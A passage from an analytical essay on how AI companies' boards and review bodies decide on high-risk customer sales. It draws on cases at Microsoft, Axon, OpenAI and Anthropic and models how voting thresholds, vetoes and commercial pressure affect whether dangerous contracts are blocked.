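Microsoft, whose business is much closer to that of the company in the example, has reviewed risky AI uses internally since 2019. Employees submit a case to the Sensitive Uses team if a product or project could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a tool that a customer could use against protesters should qualify even if the customer has promised not to use it that way.

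According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team has handled more than 1,900 submissions, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of the recent cases, or roughly 130, were custom systems for particular customers, which are the closest to a review of sales. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences and a tenth in financial services. The company did not break down the rest by field, so military and police customers could make up a large part of it or very little.

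These figures count submissions, so they don't show how often the team objects. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports Microsoft's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the team's work as "hands-on counseling" for high-impact uses. Counseling can improve a project a great deal, for example by persuading engineers to keep a human in the loop, but it is less clear whether the team can stop a contract when the head of sales disagrees.

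The team belongs to the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft explained in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that the office also defines a class of "restricted uses", which typically limit what employees may develop or deploy. This power may matter more than the team's advice, because a salesperson has less room to argue with a standing restriction than with advice on a single deal.

Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly meet a board committee that covers environmental, social and public policy, so that directors can see the programme's progress. Microsoft has not described the committee as voting on individual customers.

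### The Israeli unit that lost its services

Microsoft's best-known refusal came about differently, and none of the company's three main accounts of it mentions the Sensitive Uses team. In the first, published in May, Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns that Israel's military was using the company's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. Employ ‌ees' complaints and press reports had prompted Microsoft to investigate, according to Fortune. Its staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that the technology had harmed anyone or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

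On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms of service forbid this. Nine days later the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying that the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

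The two reviews reached opposite results about the same customer under the same terms within about four months, and the most obvious difference between them is the information the reviewers began with. By September they knew which unit and what kind of data to look for. Growing public pressure may also have contributed to the different result. But the better information probably explains how Microsoft could find the evidence at all, since it had ruled out looking at the customer's files and had to search its own financial records, documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that published a shareholder proposal on the subject, criticized Microsoft because journalists had found the misuse when the company's own human rights checks had not.

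Some of the staff closest to the customer may have been poorly suited to report concerns about it. *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, from Ynetnews, cites people familiar with the inquiry who said that several employees managing projects with the unit, known as Unit 8200, had served in it or were still reservists. They had conflicting loyalties after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It would be unfair to assume that they hid anything. But companies that sell to armed forces often assign former soldiers to those accounts, because they have security clearances and understand the customer. Such companies shouldn't rely on these employees as their main source of warnings.

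Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promised a stronger review of national security work before the company signs contracts, closer oversight of employees' foreign security clearances, and a new channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. It also noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If so, the refusal ended only Microsoft's involvement in the surveillance. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the data's contents, so the inquiry could not determine how much surveillance there had been.

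A footnote in the same document describes a case-by-case review. In the weeks after the October 2023 attack, Israel asked Microsoft for emergency help in rescuing hostages, beyond the normal commercial terms. Microsoft approved some requests and denied others. It has not published how many there were, who decided or what it refused. Those details would be useful to an AI company's board, which would have to judge similar requests for special access from governments in an emergency.

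### A launch without the joint board's approval

Microsoft also shared a review body with OpenAI, whose models it builds into its own products. The two companies set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to examine powerful models before release. The board was supposed to review any model that crossed capability thresholds the companies had agreed on. Its record is also relevant to sales, because it stood between OpenAI and its most important commercial partner.

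In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the joint board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

Nobody told OpenAI's own directors about the test, according to Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so they were not in a position to object. Hagey wrote that one director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting. Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the three.

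The joint board seems never to have had the chance to refuse the Indian test, because Microsoft already had the model and its engineers could start without waiting for approval. A technical lock, like the one on special access in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, would have helped more than another rule. Boards can more easily follow Toner's example and request documents, since a director who accepts a chief executive's word that a review took place is relying on the person the review is meant to check.

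### Axon's advice from outside

Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and other police equipment. In the years before 2022, it consulted a board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers about the ethics of its AI products. The board could only advise. It reviewed products that Axon brought to it, not individual police forces, so its work was closer to a release review than a sales review.

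According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon followed some of the board's advice, keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing a tool for collecting data from social media. It rejected other advice. The statement does not give the number of recommendations Axon followed or rejected.

The board spent more than a year on a proposal for drones carrying Tasers, according to The Markup (2023). Axon wanted a small trial in which police would use the drone only when it might help them avoid firing a gun. In May 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against the trial. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need.

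On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* points out that the ethics board had never considered this use. Members had pleaded with the company to hold back. They were arguing against an idea that Rick Smith, the chief executive they advised, had promoted since at least 2019, according to Fortune (2022).

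Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day, which the board's vote had not persuaded it to do. Smith described the announcement as an attempt to start a conversation, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). But members can resign only once, and Axon bought a maker of military drones the following year. Axon also followed the advice it had accepted only for as long as it agreed with it. In December 2025, six years after the board had led it to give up facial recognition, it began a trial of the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada, Sentinel Colorado reported.

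### Who restricted Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to offer it to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

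The Financial Times reported that members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had encouraged the restriction. This is some of the best public evidence that the trustees influence decisions about who may use a model, but the trust has no known power to choose customers itself.

Management appears to have made the decision. Anthropic presented it as the company's own choice and stated in the model's technical report that its scaling policy had not required it. No vote by the directors has become public. It is unclear from the public record how much the trustees' encouragement mattered. The executives may well have already wanted to restrict the model, in which case it changed little, or the trustees may have helped people inside the company who were arguing for caution.

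Restricting Mythos was a release decision that immediately required a series of sales decisions, because someone had to choose which organisations would get the model. Anthropic has said far more about the organisations it accepted than about any it turned away. Its executives could restrict Mythos in April and add a doubtful customer in May without reversing anything they had announced.

### Why some reviews stopped a sale

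A review body's formal power is a weak predictor of its success. NSO's committee had a veto, yet the company repeatedly had to cut off customers for abuse. Axon's advisers had no formal power, but they stopped a product for a time by resigning. A binding vote is probably still worth having, because Axon could ignore an 8–4 majority without consequence until the members made it embarrassing. But a vote isn't enough when the people who hold it also depend on the revenue or don't know what the customer is doing.

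Information seems to have mattered more. Microsoft acted once it had an allegation precise enough to check against its own records. NSO's terminations mostly followed outside complaints. The joint safety board and OpenAI's directors could not act on a test they had not heard about. It also helped that Microsoft and Anthropic could act alone, since Microsoft could switch off a subscription on its own computers and Anthropic withheld a model it had not yet handed over.

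The published record consists largely of failures and late interventions, because a review that rejects a bad deal in its first week leaves no victims, leak or news story. NSO's rejected deals and Microsoft's declined applications may include sales that would have been disastrous. This bias toward failures could be large, so these cases do not show that reviews before signature are useless. It also gives companies a reason to publish how many sales they refuse and at what stage, as NSO partly did.

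### From spyware and Tasers to AI models

An AI company's board would have some advantages over NSO's committee. Pegasus was NSO's main business, so refusing risky governments threatened the company's survival. A company as large as Anthropic could turn down the ministry's $2 billion without much trouble. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can also see much of what customers do with it, if its contracts allow this.

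Other differences make sales review harder for an AI company. NSO had about 60 customers, so its executives could discuss each one. An AI company with thousands of large accounts must rely on a trigger to select the few that need review, and NSO's rejection rate is almost no evidence of how well that would work. Pegasus also has one purpose, which makes its worst use easy to imagine, whereas an unfiltered AI model could help the ministry with translation, logistics, surveillance and weapons design.

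The Axon case applies mainly to bodies that can only advise. A trust with a right to be consulted about the ministry's contract might be in much the same position as Axon's ethics board, with public resignation as its strongest threat. The comparison is weaker for the product. Axon had to announce its Taser drone to sell it to schools, and anyone near the drone could see it, whereas the ministry's contract could stay secret for years.

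The comparison with spyware is probably most misleading when it comes to detection. Pegasus can leave traces on the phone it infects, and researchers have used them to prove that particular people were targets. If the ministry instead used an AI model to sort through intercepted calls and pick out journalists, the evidence would be in the ministry's files and perhaps in the seller's logs, not on the journalists' phones. Outsiders caught much of the known misuse at NSO and Microsoft, but here they would have far less evidence. Before approving the sale, directors would therefore need the contract to give them their own source of information, such as a right for the seller's safety staff to inspect records of use. If the ministry refused on grounds of secrecy and the directors approved the sale anyway, they would probably never discover any misuse.

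## Majority votes, supermajorities and vetoes

If the ministry's contract reaches the seven directors and they disagree about it, the outcome depends on the company's voting rules. These include details few of them will have looked up, such as how many directors must attend and what happens if the board reaches no decision.

### Who attends and who abstains

A board can act at a meeting only with a quorum, a minimum number of directors present. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets this at a majority of all seats unless the company's rules differ. Four of the seven directors therefore make a quorum, and if only four attend, three of them are a majority and can approve the $2 billion contract. *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* uses the same numbers to illustrate a similar rule in California. Delaware also lets the bylaws lower the quorum to a third of the seats. On this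 board that would be three directors, two of whom could approve the contract.

This can mean that an opponent of the sale helps it pass by attending the meeting. The two founders and the investor are one short of a quorum. If one of the trust's four directors comes to argue against the contract, she completes the quorum and loses three votes to one. If all four stay away, the board can't vote.

Vacant seats count towards the total when working out a majority of the board. In the Delaware case *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the last remaining director on a three-seat board issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary. He had no authority to do either, because one director is not a majority of three seats.

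Abstaining usually has the same effect as voting no, because the sale needs a majority of the directors present. If three directors vote for the sale, two vote against and two abstain, it fails, since three is not a majority of seven. If the two who would have abstained leave before the vote, the same three are a majority of the remaining five, and the sale passes.

The model charter clause avoids these problems by requiring five directors to approve, however many attend. But a fixed number can become easier to reach if the board grows. In Delaware the bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter does, so four directors who lack a fifth vote might be able to add two seats and seek it from the new members. A percentage adjusts to the size of the board, though the drafters have to specify whether vacant seats count. The 75% that AI Lab Watch found in an earlier Anthropic charter would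 mean six votes on a board of seven. If one seat were vacant, it would still mean six votes if all seats counted, but five if only sitting directors did. The simplest solution is to fix both the number of votes and the number of seats in the charter.

### What happens if the board does not decide

A company can adopt the rule "no sale unless the board approves" or the rule "the sale goes ahead unless the board stops it". If a board has seven directors who all vote yes or no, and a simple majority decides, the two rules give the same result, because either at least four directors support the sale or at least four oppose it.

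If too few directors attend, some abstain, or nobody tells the board about a sale, the company doesn't sell under a rule that requires board approval, but does sell under a rule that only lets the board veto sales. The approval rule also gives executives a reason to bring the contract to the directors promptly, while under the veto rule they gain by saying nothing.

The difference between requiring a vote to approve a sale and requiring one to stop it is much larger under a supermajority rule. On a seven-member board, any three directors can block the ministry's contract if approval takes five votes, or save it if stopping it takes five. A charter that says only "a five-sevenths vote of the board shall decide" doesn't specify which of these rules applies.

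Ties usually count as refusals, because three votes are not a majority of six. Anthropic's board was an exception before the company's stock market listing. With one of the trust's seats vacant, the tie-breaking vote that loops described would have let the chief executive settle any three-to-three split. Negotiating the contract himself would probably not have counted as a conflict of interest that barred him from casting that vote.

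It is unclear whether the new charter adopted at the listing in November kept this tie-break. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues, but this applies to stockholder votes, and stockholders don't vote on customer contracts.

A board of seven can tie only if a seat is empty or a director doesn't vote, which could easily happen again. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust's directors will be a majority of the board's authorised members, which means a majority of the seats, filled or empty. One of the trust's four seats also needs an additional approval, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and a disagreement over that approval could leave the seat empty. The board would then again have three trust directors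 and three others, who could tie.

### How voting rules change a group's mistakes

A higher threshold makes a sale harder to approve, whether the sale is dangerous or not. Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the consequences for groups whose members sometimes make mistakes. In their model, a committee of *n* members considers projects, some good and some bad, and accepts a project if at least *k* members approve it. Each member approves a good project more often than a bad one, but does not always judge correctly. If each approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, independently of the others, the committee accepts it with this probability:

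P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *j* members approve.

To apply this to the seven directors, call a sale dangerous if they ought to refuse it and harmless if they ought to approve it. Suppose each director opposes a dangerous sale with probability 0.6 and approves it with probability 0.4. There are 35 ways to pick four directors out of seven, so the chance that exactly four approve is 35 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6³, or 19.4%. The chances of exactly five, six and seven approvals are 7.7%, 1.7% and 0.2%. In total, a majority approves the sale 29% of the time, so the board blocks it the other 71%. If approval takes five votes, the board blocks the sale 90% of the time.

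The table gives the results for each threshold. "Under pressure" means that each director's chance of opposing a dangerous sale falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The last column is based on an assumed 0.1 chance that each director opposes a harmless sale.

| Votes needed to approve | Blocks a dangerous sale | Blocks it under pressure | Blocks it five times running (no pressure) | Blocks a harmless sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
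| Four of seven | 71% | 29% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Five of seven | 90% | 58% | 60% | 2.6% |
| Six of seven | 98% | 84% | 91% | 15% |
| All seven | 99.8% | 97% | 99% | 52% |

When each director is more likely than not to oppose a dangerous sale, a majority vote of a seven-member board is more likely to block it than one director deciding alone. The board becomes less likely to block it than a single director if pressure makes each director more likely to approve. For example, if each director has a 40% chance of opposing the sale, a majority vote blocks it 29% of the time. Requiring five votes to approve the sale keeps the chance of blocking it above 40%.

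Under the same formula, the drafting points make a large difference. If the board grows to nine members and the charter still requires five approvals, the directors block 73% of dangerous sales instead of 90%. If the charter requires five of seven votes to stop a sale, rather than to approve one, they block only 42%.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how many harmless sales the company is willing to lose. Raising the threshold from four votes to five stops about 19 more dangerous sales in every hundred, and about 2 more harmless ones. Going from five to six stops 8 more dangerous sales and 12 more harmless ones, and going from six to unanimity stops 2 more dangerous sales and 37 more harmless ones.

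Sah and Stiglitz compared these gains and losses in money. If half the sales that reach a vote are dangerous, requiring six votes is better than requiring five only when a dangerous sale does at least 1.6 times as much damage as a harmless one earns. Requiring unanimity is better than requiring six votes when a dangerous sale does about 22 times as much damage. A simple majority is best in the special case where members make both kinds of mistake equally often and the average project would break even.

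They also proved that a committee should demand more agreement when more of the projects before it are bad. The review trigger raises the share of bad sales among those a board sees. In the earlier example, 0.4% of the company's contracts were high-risk, but nearly half of those that reached the board were. It can therefore be sensible to set a much higher voting threshold for flagged contracts than would be reasonable for ordinary ones.

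The model includes only the organisation's own profits and losses, but much of the damage from a high-risk sale may fall on outsiders. Directors who look only at the company's accounts will therefore choose a lower threshold than directors who also consider harm to outsiders. If the ministry could use an unfiltered AI model to cause thousands of deaths, the damage could easily exceed 22 times the profit on a typical harmless sale, and unanimity would be the best of the four rules. But unanimity would also block half of all harmless sales, and executives would soon press to abolish the rule. Requiring five or six votes seems more durable, especially if someone outside the board can also refuse a sale.

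### Offering the same sale again

A customer that is refused can try again, and it needs only one approval. The ministry might come back with a slightly different contract, or wait until the company has had a bad quarter. If it offers the same dangerous deal five times and the directors vote afresh each time, the chance that they block it every time is 0.71⁵, or 18%, under majority rule. The chance rises to 60% if approval takes five votes and 91% if it takes six. If the directors are under pressure each time, these figures fall to 0.2%, 7% and 42%.

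Sah and Stiglitz studied a similar arrangement, which they called a polyarchy. A project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, and the organisation accepts it as soon as any reviewer approves. The organisation therefore rejects fewer good projects by mistake, but it accepts more bad ones than a committee would.

It is a strong assumption that directors vote afresh on each offer, because they may remember why they refused and refuse again. If they always repeat their first vote, later offers change nothing. But a persistent customer learns which directors object and can rewrite the contract to satisfy one or two of them without making it much safer. The true figures probably lie between those for one vote and those for five fresh votes.

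The company could forbid resubmission unless the customer has changed whatever the directors objected to, but a total ban would make mistaken refusals permanent. Allowing one appeal may be a good compromise. With a six-vote rule and one fresh reconsideration, the board would end up blocking 96% of dangerous sales and only 2% of harmless ones. Both figures are better than those for a single vote under the five-vote rule, provided that the directors actually reconsider.

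### Adding a veto outside the board

Suppose a trust must also consent to each high-risk sale, and it refuses 80% of dangerous ones, independently of the directors. Under majority rule the directors approve 29% of dangerous sales and the trust lets through a fifth of those, so together they block about 94%. Under pressure the directors approve 71%, but the board and trust still block 86% if the trustees don't feel the pressure. If the trustees feel it too and refuse only half, the share blocked drops to 64%.

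The veto also blocks some harmless sales. If the trust wrongly refuses one in ten, the company loses about 10% of them under majority rule, compared with 0.3% without the trust. Combining the veto with a five-vote rule blocks 98% of dangerous sales when there is no pressure and 92% when only the directors are under pressure, but it also blocks 12% of harmless sales. The six-vote rule on its own blocks about as many dangerous sales when there is no pressure, but it blocks fewer when the directors are under pressure and also blocks more harmless sales.

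This arrangement is close to what Sah and Stiglitz called a hierarchy, where a project goes to the next reviewer only if the previous one has approved it, so the later reviewer has fewer cases to read. If half of the 34 high-risk sales in the earlier example were dangerous, the trustees would see about 22 a year, because the directors would already have refused the rest. The process is slower, though, because the trustees can't start until the board has finished. A charter could set the trustees a deadline, but it should count a missed deadline as a refusal, or a busy trust will approve sales by default.

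A power to order a halt would achieve less than this consent right, because the trustees can only halt sales they know about. If they hear about only half of the sales that the board approves, they stop 40% of the dangerous ones instead of 80%. Under majority rule, the share of all dangerous sales stopped by either the board or the trustees then falls from 94% to 83%.

### Directors who vote alike

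All these figures assume that the directors judge independently. At the other extreme, all seven might follow the same person and always vote the same way. If that person opposes a dangerous sale with probability 0.6, the board blocks it 60% of the time under any voting threshold, including unanimity.

| Rule | Directors judge independently | All seven vote alike |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 71% | 60% |
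| Five of seven | 90% | 60% |
| Six of seven | 98% | 60% |
| Four of seven, plus the trust's veto | 94% | 92% |
| Five of seven, plus the trust's veto | 98% | 92% |

Seven independent directors deciding by simple majority therefore block more dangerous sales than seven followers who must be unanimous. The followers also refuse 10% of harmless sales under every rule, because they all repeat one person's mistakes. The trust's veto remains effective because the trustees judge sales separately from the board. Even an outsider who opposes dangerous sales only 60% of the time, like each director, would raise the share blocked from 60% to 84% when added to a board of followers.

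One director who always votes the same way can make a board much less likely to block dangerous sales. Suppose the chief executive always votes for contracts he has negotiated, while the other directors still judge independently. Under majority rule, a full board of seven then blocks 54% of dangerous sales. With one seat vacant, the board blocks 68%, because a sale still needs four votes and there are fewer directors to supply them. But if the chief executive can also break ties, as at Anthropic before the listing, a board with one vacancy blocks only 34%. Whether a vacancy makes the board safer therefore depends on whether the chief executive can break ties.

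Directors' votes can also be correlated when the directors never influence one another, because some dangers are easier to see than others. Suppose each director opposes an obviously dangerous sale with probability 0.9 and a well-disguised one with probability 0.3. If the two kinds are equally common, the average probability of opposing a dangerous sale is still 0.6. But the board now blocks only 56% of dangerous sales if approval requires a majority, 68% if it requires five votes and 84% if it requires six. The board blocks nearly all the obvious ones but misses most of the disguised ones unless approval requires six votes.

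### Where the model is too simple

The 0.6 and the other probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true values for an AI company's board. The comparisons between rules are more reliable than the percentages, but some of the comparisons would change if directors were much better or worse at spotting danger.

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members share the same aims and differ only in judgment. The founders and the trust's directors may have different aims, in which case the threshold also determines whose aims prevail. When all seven vote, the trust's four directors can block the ministry's contract under majority rule only if all four vote against it. If approval takes five votes, three of them can block it.

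The model also leaves out discussion, since each member reports only a yes or a no. In a real meeting, a director who knows that the ministry has spied on journalists can tell the other six. Their votes will then be less independent but much better informed. If discussion raises the directors' shared chance of opposing a dangerous sale to 0.9, and they all vote the same way, the board will block 90% of such sales under any voting rule. Agreement is a problem mainly when it comes from deference or a poor briefing.

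Changing the threshold may also change how directors vote. A director might find it harder to refuse a $2 billion contract if her vote alone would block it than if she expected others to refuse too. Another might approve a sale carelessly because she expects her colleagues, or the trust, to catch any mistake. Sah and Stiglitz found conditions under which members have no reason to vote differently when the threshold changes, but they considered only members who vote on their own information.

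A company can protect the directors' independence fairly easily. It could ask each of them to write down a provisional vote, with reasons, before the chief executive speaks. The safety officer could brief them without the sales team in the room, and the trustees could have their own adviser and the right to question staff. The adviser may be the most valuable of these measures. If the directors and trustees all rely on one account of the deal that leaves out what the ministry plans to do, they could all approve the sale in good faith under any of these voting rules.

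## Why boards give way to commercial pressure

A voting rule sets how many directors must approve the ministry's contract, but five of them might read a frank assessment of the danger and approve it anyway. The usual explanation is commercial pressure, and the argument for it has four premises.

1. People who can choose, replace or desert the directors gain from high-risk sales.
2. The executives who want a sale control what the directors learn about it, and when.
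3. A refusal costs the company money at once, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and would fall mostly on outsiders.
4. A deal that the directors refuse can come back in another form.

If all four are true, a board that can refuse dangerous sales will probably still approve many of them, even if none of its members is greedy or careless.

### Investors, founders and staff

The first premise is true at an ordinary company, because the stockholders who elect the directors also own the profits. It is only partly true at Anthropic, where trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors, and at OpenAI, where a foundation with a 26% stake chooses all of them.

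Investors who can't vote a director out can still withhold money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces OpenAI's 2025 restructuring partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits. SoftBank got this change without replacing any directors. A board that expects to raise money soon will consider how investors would react if it refused a sale.

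Fear of an override could have a similar effect. Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law* that he expects the people guarding Anthropic's mission to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, because they don't want to lose their positions. He was describing the arrangement before the stock market listing. Based on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees now seem to hold the override, so the trust's directors have a different group to worry about.

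Many employees own stock too. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls employees with equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the company's social mission. That claim is too broad, since Google's staff drove the company out of a Pentagon contract. But equity does give employees a financial reason to oppose refusing a contract. If the refusal lowers the share price by 3%, an employee with $2 million of stock loses $60,000.

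### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors were about as legally independent as directors can be. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, they chose their own successors, and they apparently owned little or none of the business. OpenAI had warned investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was the chair, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, came from outside the company. On 17 November everyone but Brockman joined a video call, where Altman learned that he was losing his job and his board seat. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

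According to Fried and Reiter, Microsoft, which owned 49% of the commercial company, learned of Altman's firing only moments before the announcement. Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors privately pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

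The board held out through the weekend. On 19 November it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in the removal. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

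The episode is not direct evidence of how directors vote on sales, because no customer contract was at stake. The directors' motive is also disputed. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, while Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety.

The OpenAI episode shows that people with no vote can force directors to back down. Investors could not remove the board, but the staff could take most of the company's value to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The first premise therefore has to cover people who can leave the company, not only those who can replace its directors.

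Refusing the ministry would provoke employees much less than OpenAI's board did. OpenAI's employees were defending a popular leader whom the board had dismissed suddenly and with little explanation, and some of them would presumably have welcomed a decision to turn down a weapons contract. A refusal worth 3% of revenue would more likely lead to complaints than to mass resignations. The danger is greater if the chief executive tells the directors that he will resign over a refusal. The directors, who will remember what happened at OpenAI, must then weigh losing him as well as the customer.

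### What the directors get to hear

OpenAI's directors also learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release only after it happened, according to reporting that Fried and Reiter cite. Like Microsoft's unapproved test in India, this was an extreme case. Evidence about ordinary board meetings is scarce because companies keep their minutes private.

The best evidence comes from Israel. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) studied the uncensored minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven companies in which the government held a large stake, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. They coded all 2,459 items by hand and found that 1,422 ended in a decision, while the rest were updates.

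In votes, the boards disagreed wholly or partly with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. The figure in the study's abstract is 3.3%, but in the text that is the share of votes that were not unanimous. Directors considered only one proposal in 99% of cases.

The boards still asked for more information on 8% of the items and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that boards had forced out at least two chief executives without any public sign of it.

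Low dissent doesn't prove that directors were giving way. Management may have mostly made sensible proposals, or dropped the bad ones after talking privately with the chair. The minutes leave out conversations outside the boardroom, so they can't show how often this happened. The figures also include routine business such as leases, and directors would surely object more often to contracts that a safety officer had flagged. If they objected at the same rate, a board voting on 34 high-risk sales a year, as in the earlier example, would disagree with management less than once a year.

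The directors' pay makes the result more worrying for AI companies. Ministers appointed these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and their reappointment did not in practice depend on the company's results. They had very little financial reason to please the chief executive, who attended nearly every meeting but could not by law sit on the board. They still almost always voted his way. These were government companies in one country, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach thought that the boards behaved much like those in interview studies, most of which covered listed American companies. Directors with no financial stake will probably not refuse many sales if they learn about a deal only from the people proposing it.

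Boards may give way as much because management offers them only one proposal as because they lack information. If management presents the ministry's contract as a choice between $2 billion and nothing, a director who objects to one clause can block it only by voting against the whole deal. The board could require management to present an alternative version of every high-risk sale, such as the same contract with the surveillance filters left on. Directors could then reject the worst terms and perhaps keep the customer.

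### Who pays for a refusal

The third premise is the strongest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the ministry's one-year contract has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected damage is $4 billion, twice the contract's revenue, but the expected cost to the company is only $100 million. Directors who consider only the company's accounts will easily approve the deal, while those who count everyone's losses will refuse it unless they think the ministry would do a great deal of good with the model. The gap between the two figures will be large whenever most of the damage falls on other people.

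Boards also give way because the revenue from a sale arrives next quarter, while the harm may come years later or not at all. If the board refuses, nobody will see the disaster it prevented, so the directors can't show that they were right. A refusal also looks like a loss if the finance team put the contract in its forecast before the board met.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors. This is partly because a prospectus exists to warn people who might buy shares. But board papers tend to have the same slant. They usually present harm to strangers as a risk of litigation or bad publicity, which makes it look about as large as the $5 billion in the example, not the $200 billion.

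### Anthropic's bills and its rivals

AI companies have also promised to spend very large sums. In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than those payments.

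The total is not a fixed debt, because about $213.8 billion of it depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, enough for almost two years of payments at the first year's rate. The ministry's $2 billion would cover less than 3% of the coming year's payments, so Anthropic's directors could refuse it and still pay the company's bills.

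The pressure comes more from Anthropic's need for growth. It expects about half of the commitments, $451.6 billion, to come due before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Its directors could easily give up one contract but would find it harder to give up a whole class of customers, such as armed forces that want fewer restrictions.

Because Anthropic's computing bills are fixed, how much it loses by refusing a sale also depends on whether it has spare computers. If it has already paid for computers that would otherwise stand idle, nearly all of the ministry's $2 billion is profit. If computers are scarce, it can use the same machines to serve another customer, so it loses much less by refusing. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has ordered. If so, the commitments may put less pressure on individual sales than their size suggests, at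 least until demand weakens.

Directors will also hear that a rival will take the contract if their company turns it down. Fried and Reiter doubt, for a similar reason, that one or two companies with guardians can do the public much good. They argue that companies without guardians will rush to take the business the others give up. They also cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report on a change in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had previously paused work on models that it might class as dangerous, but said it would no longer pause if a competitor released a comparable or better model.

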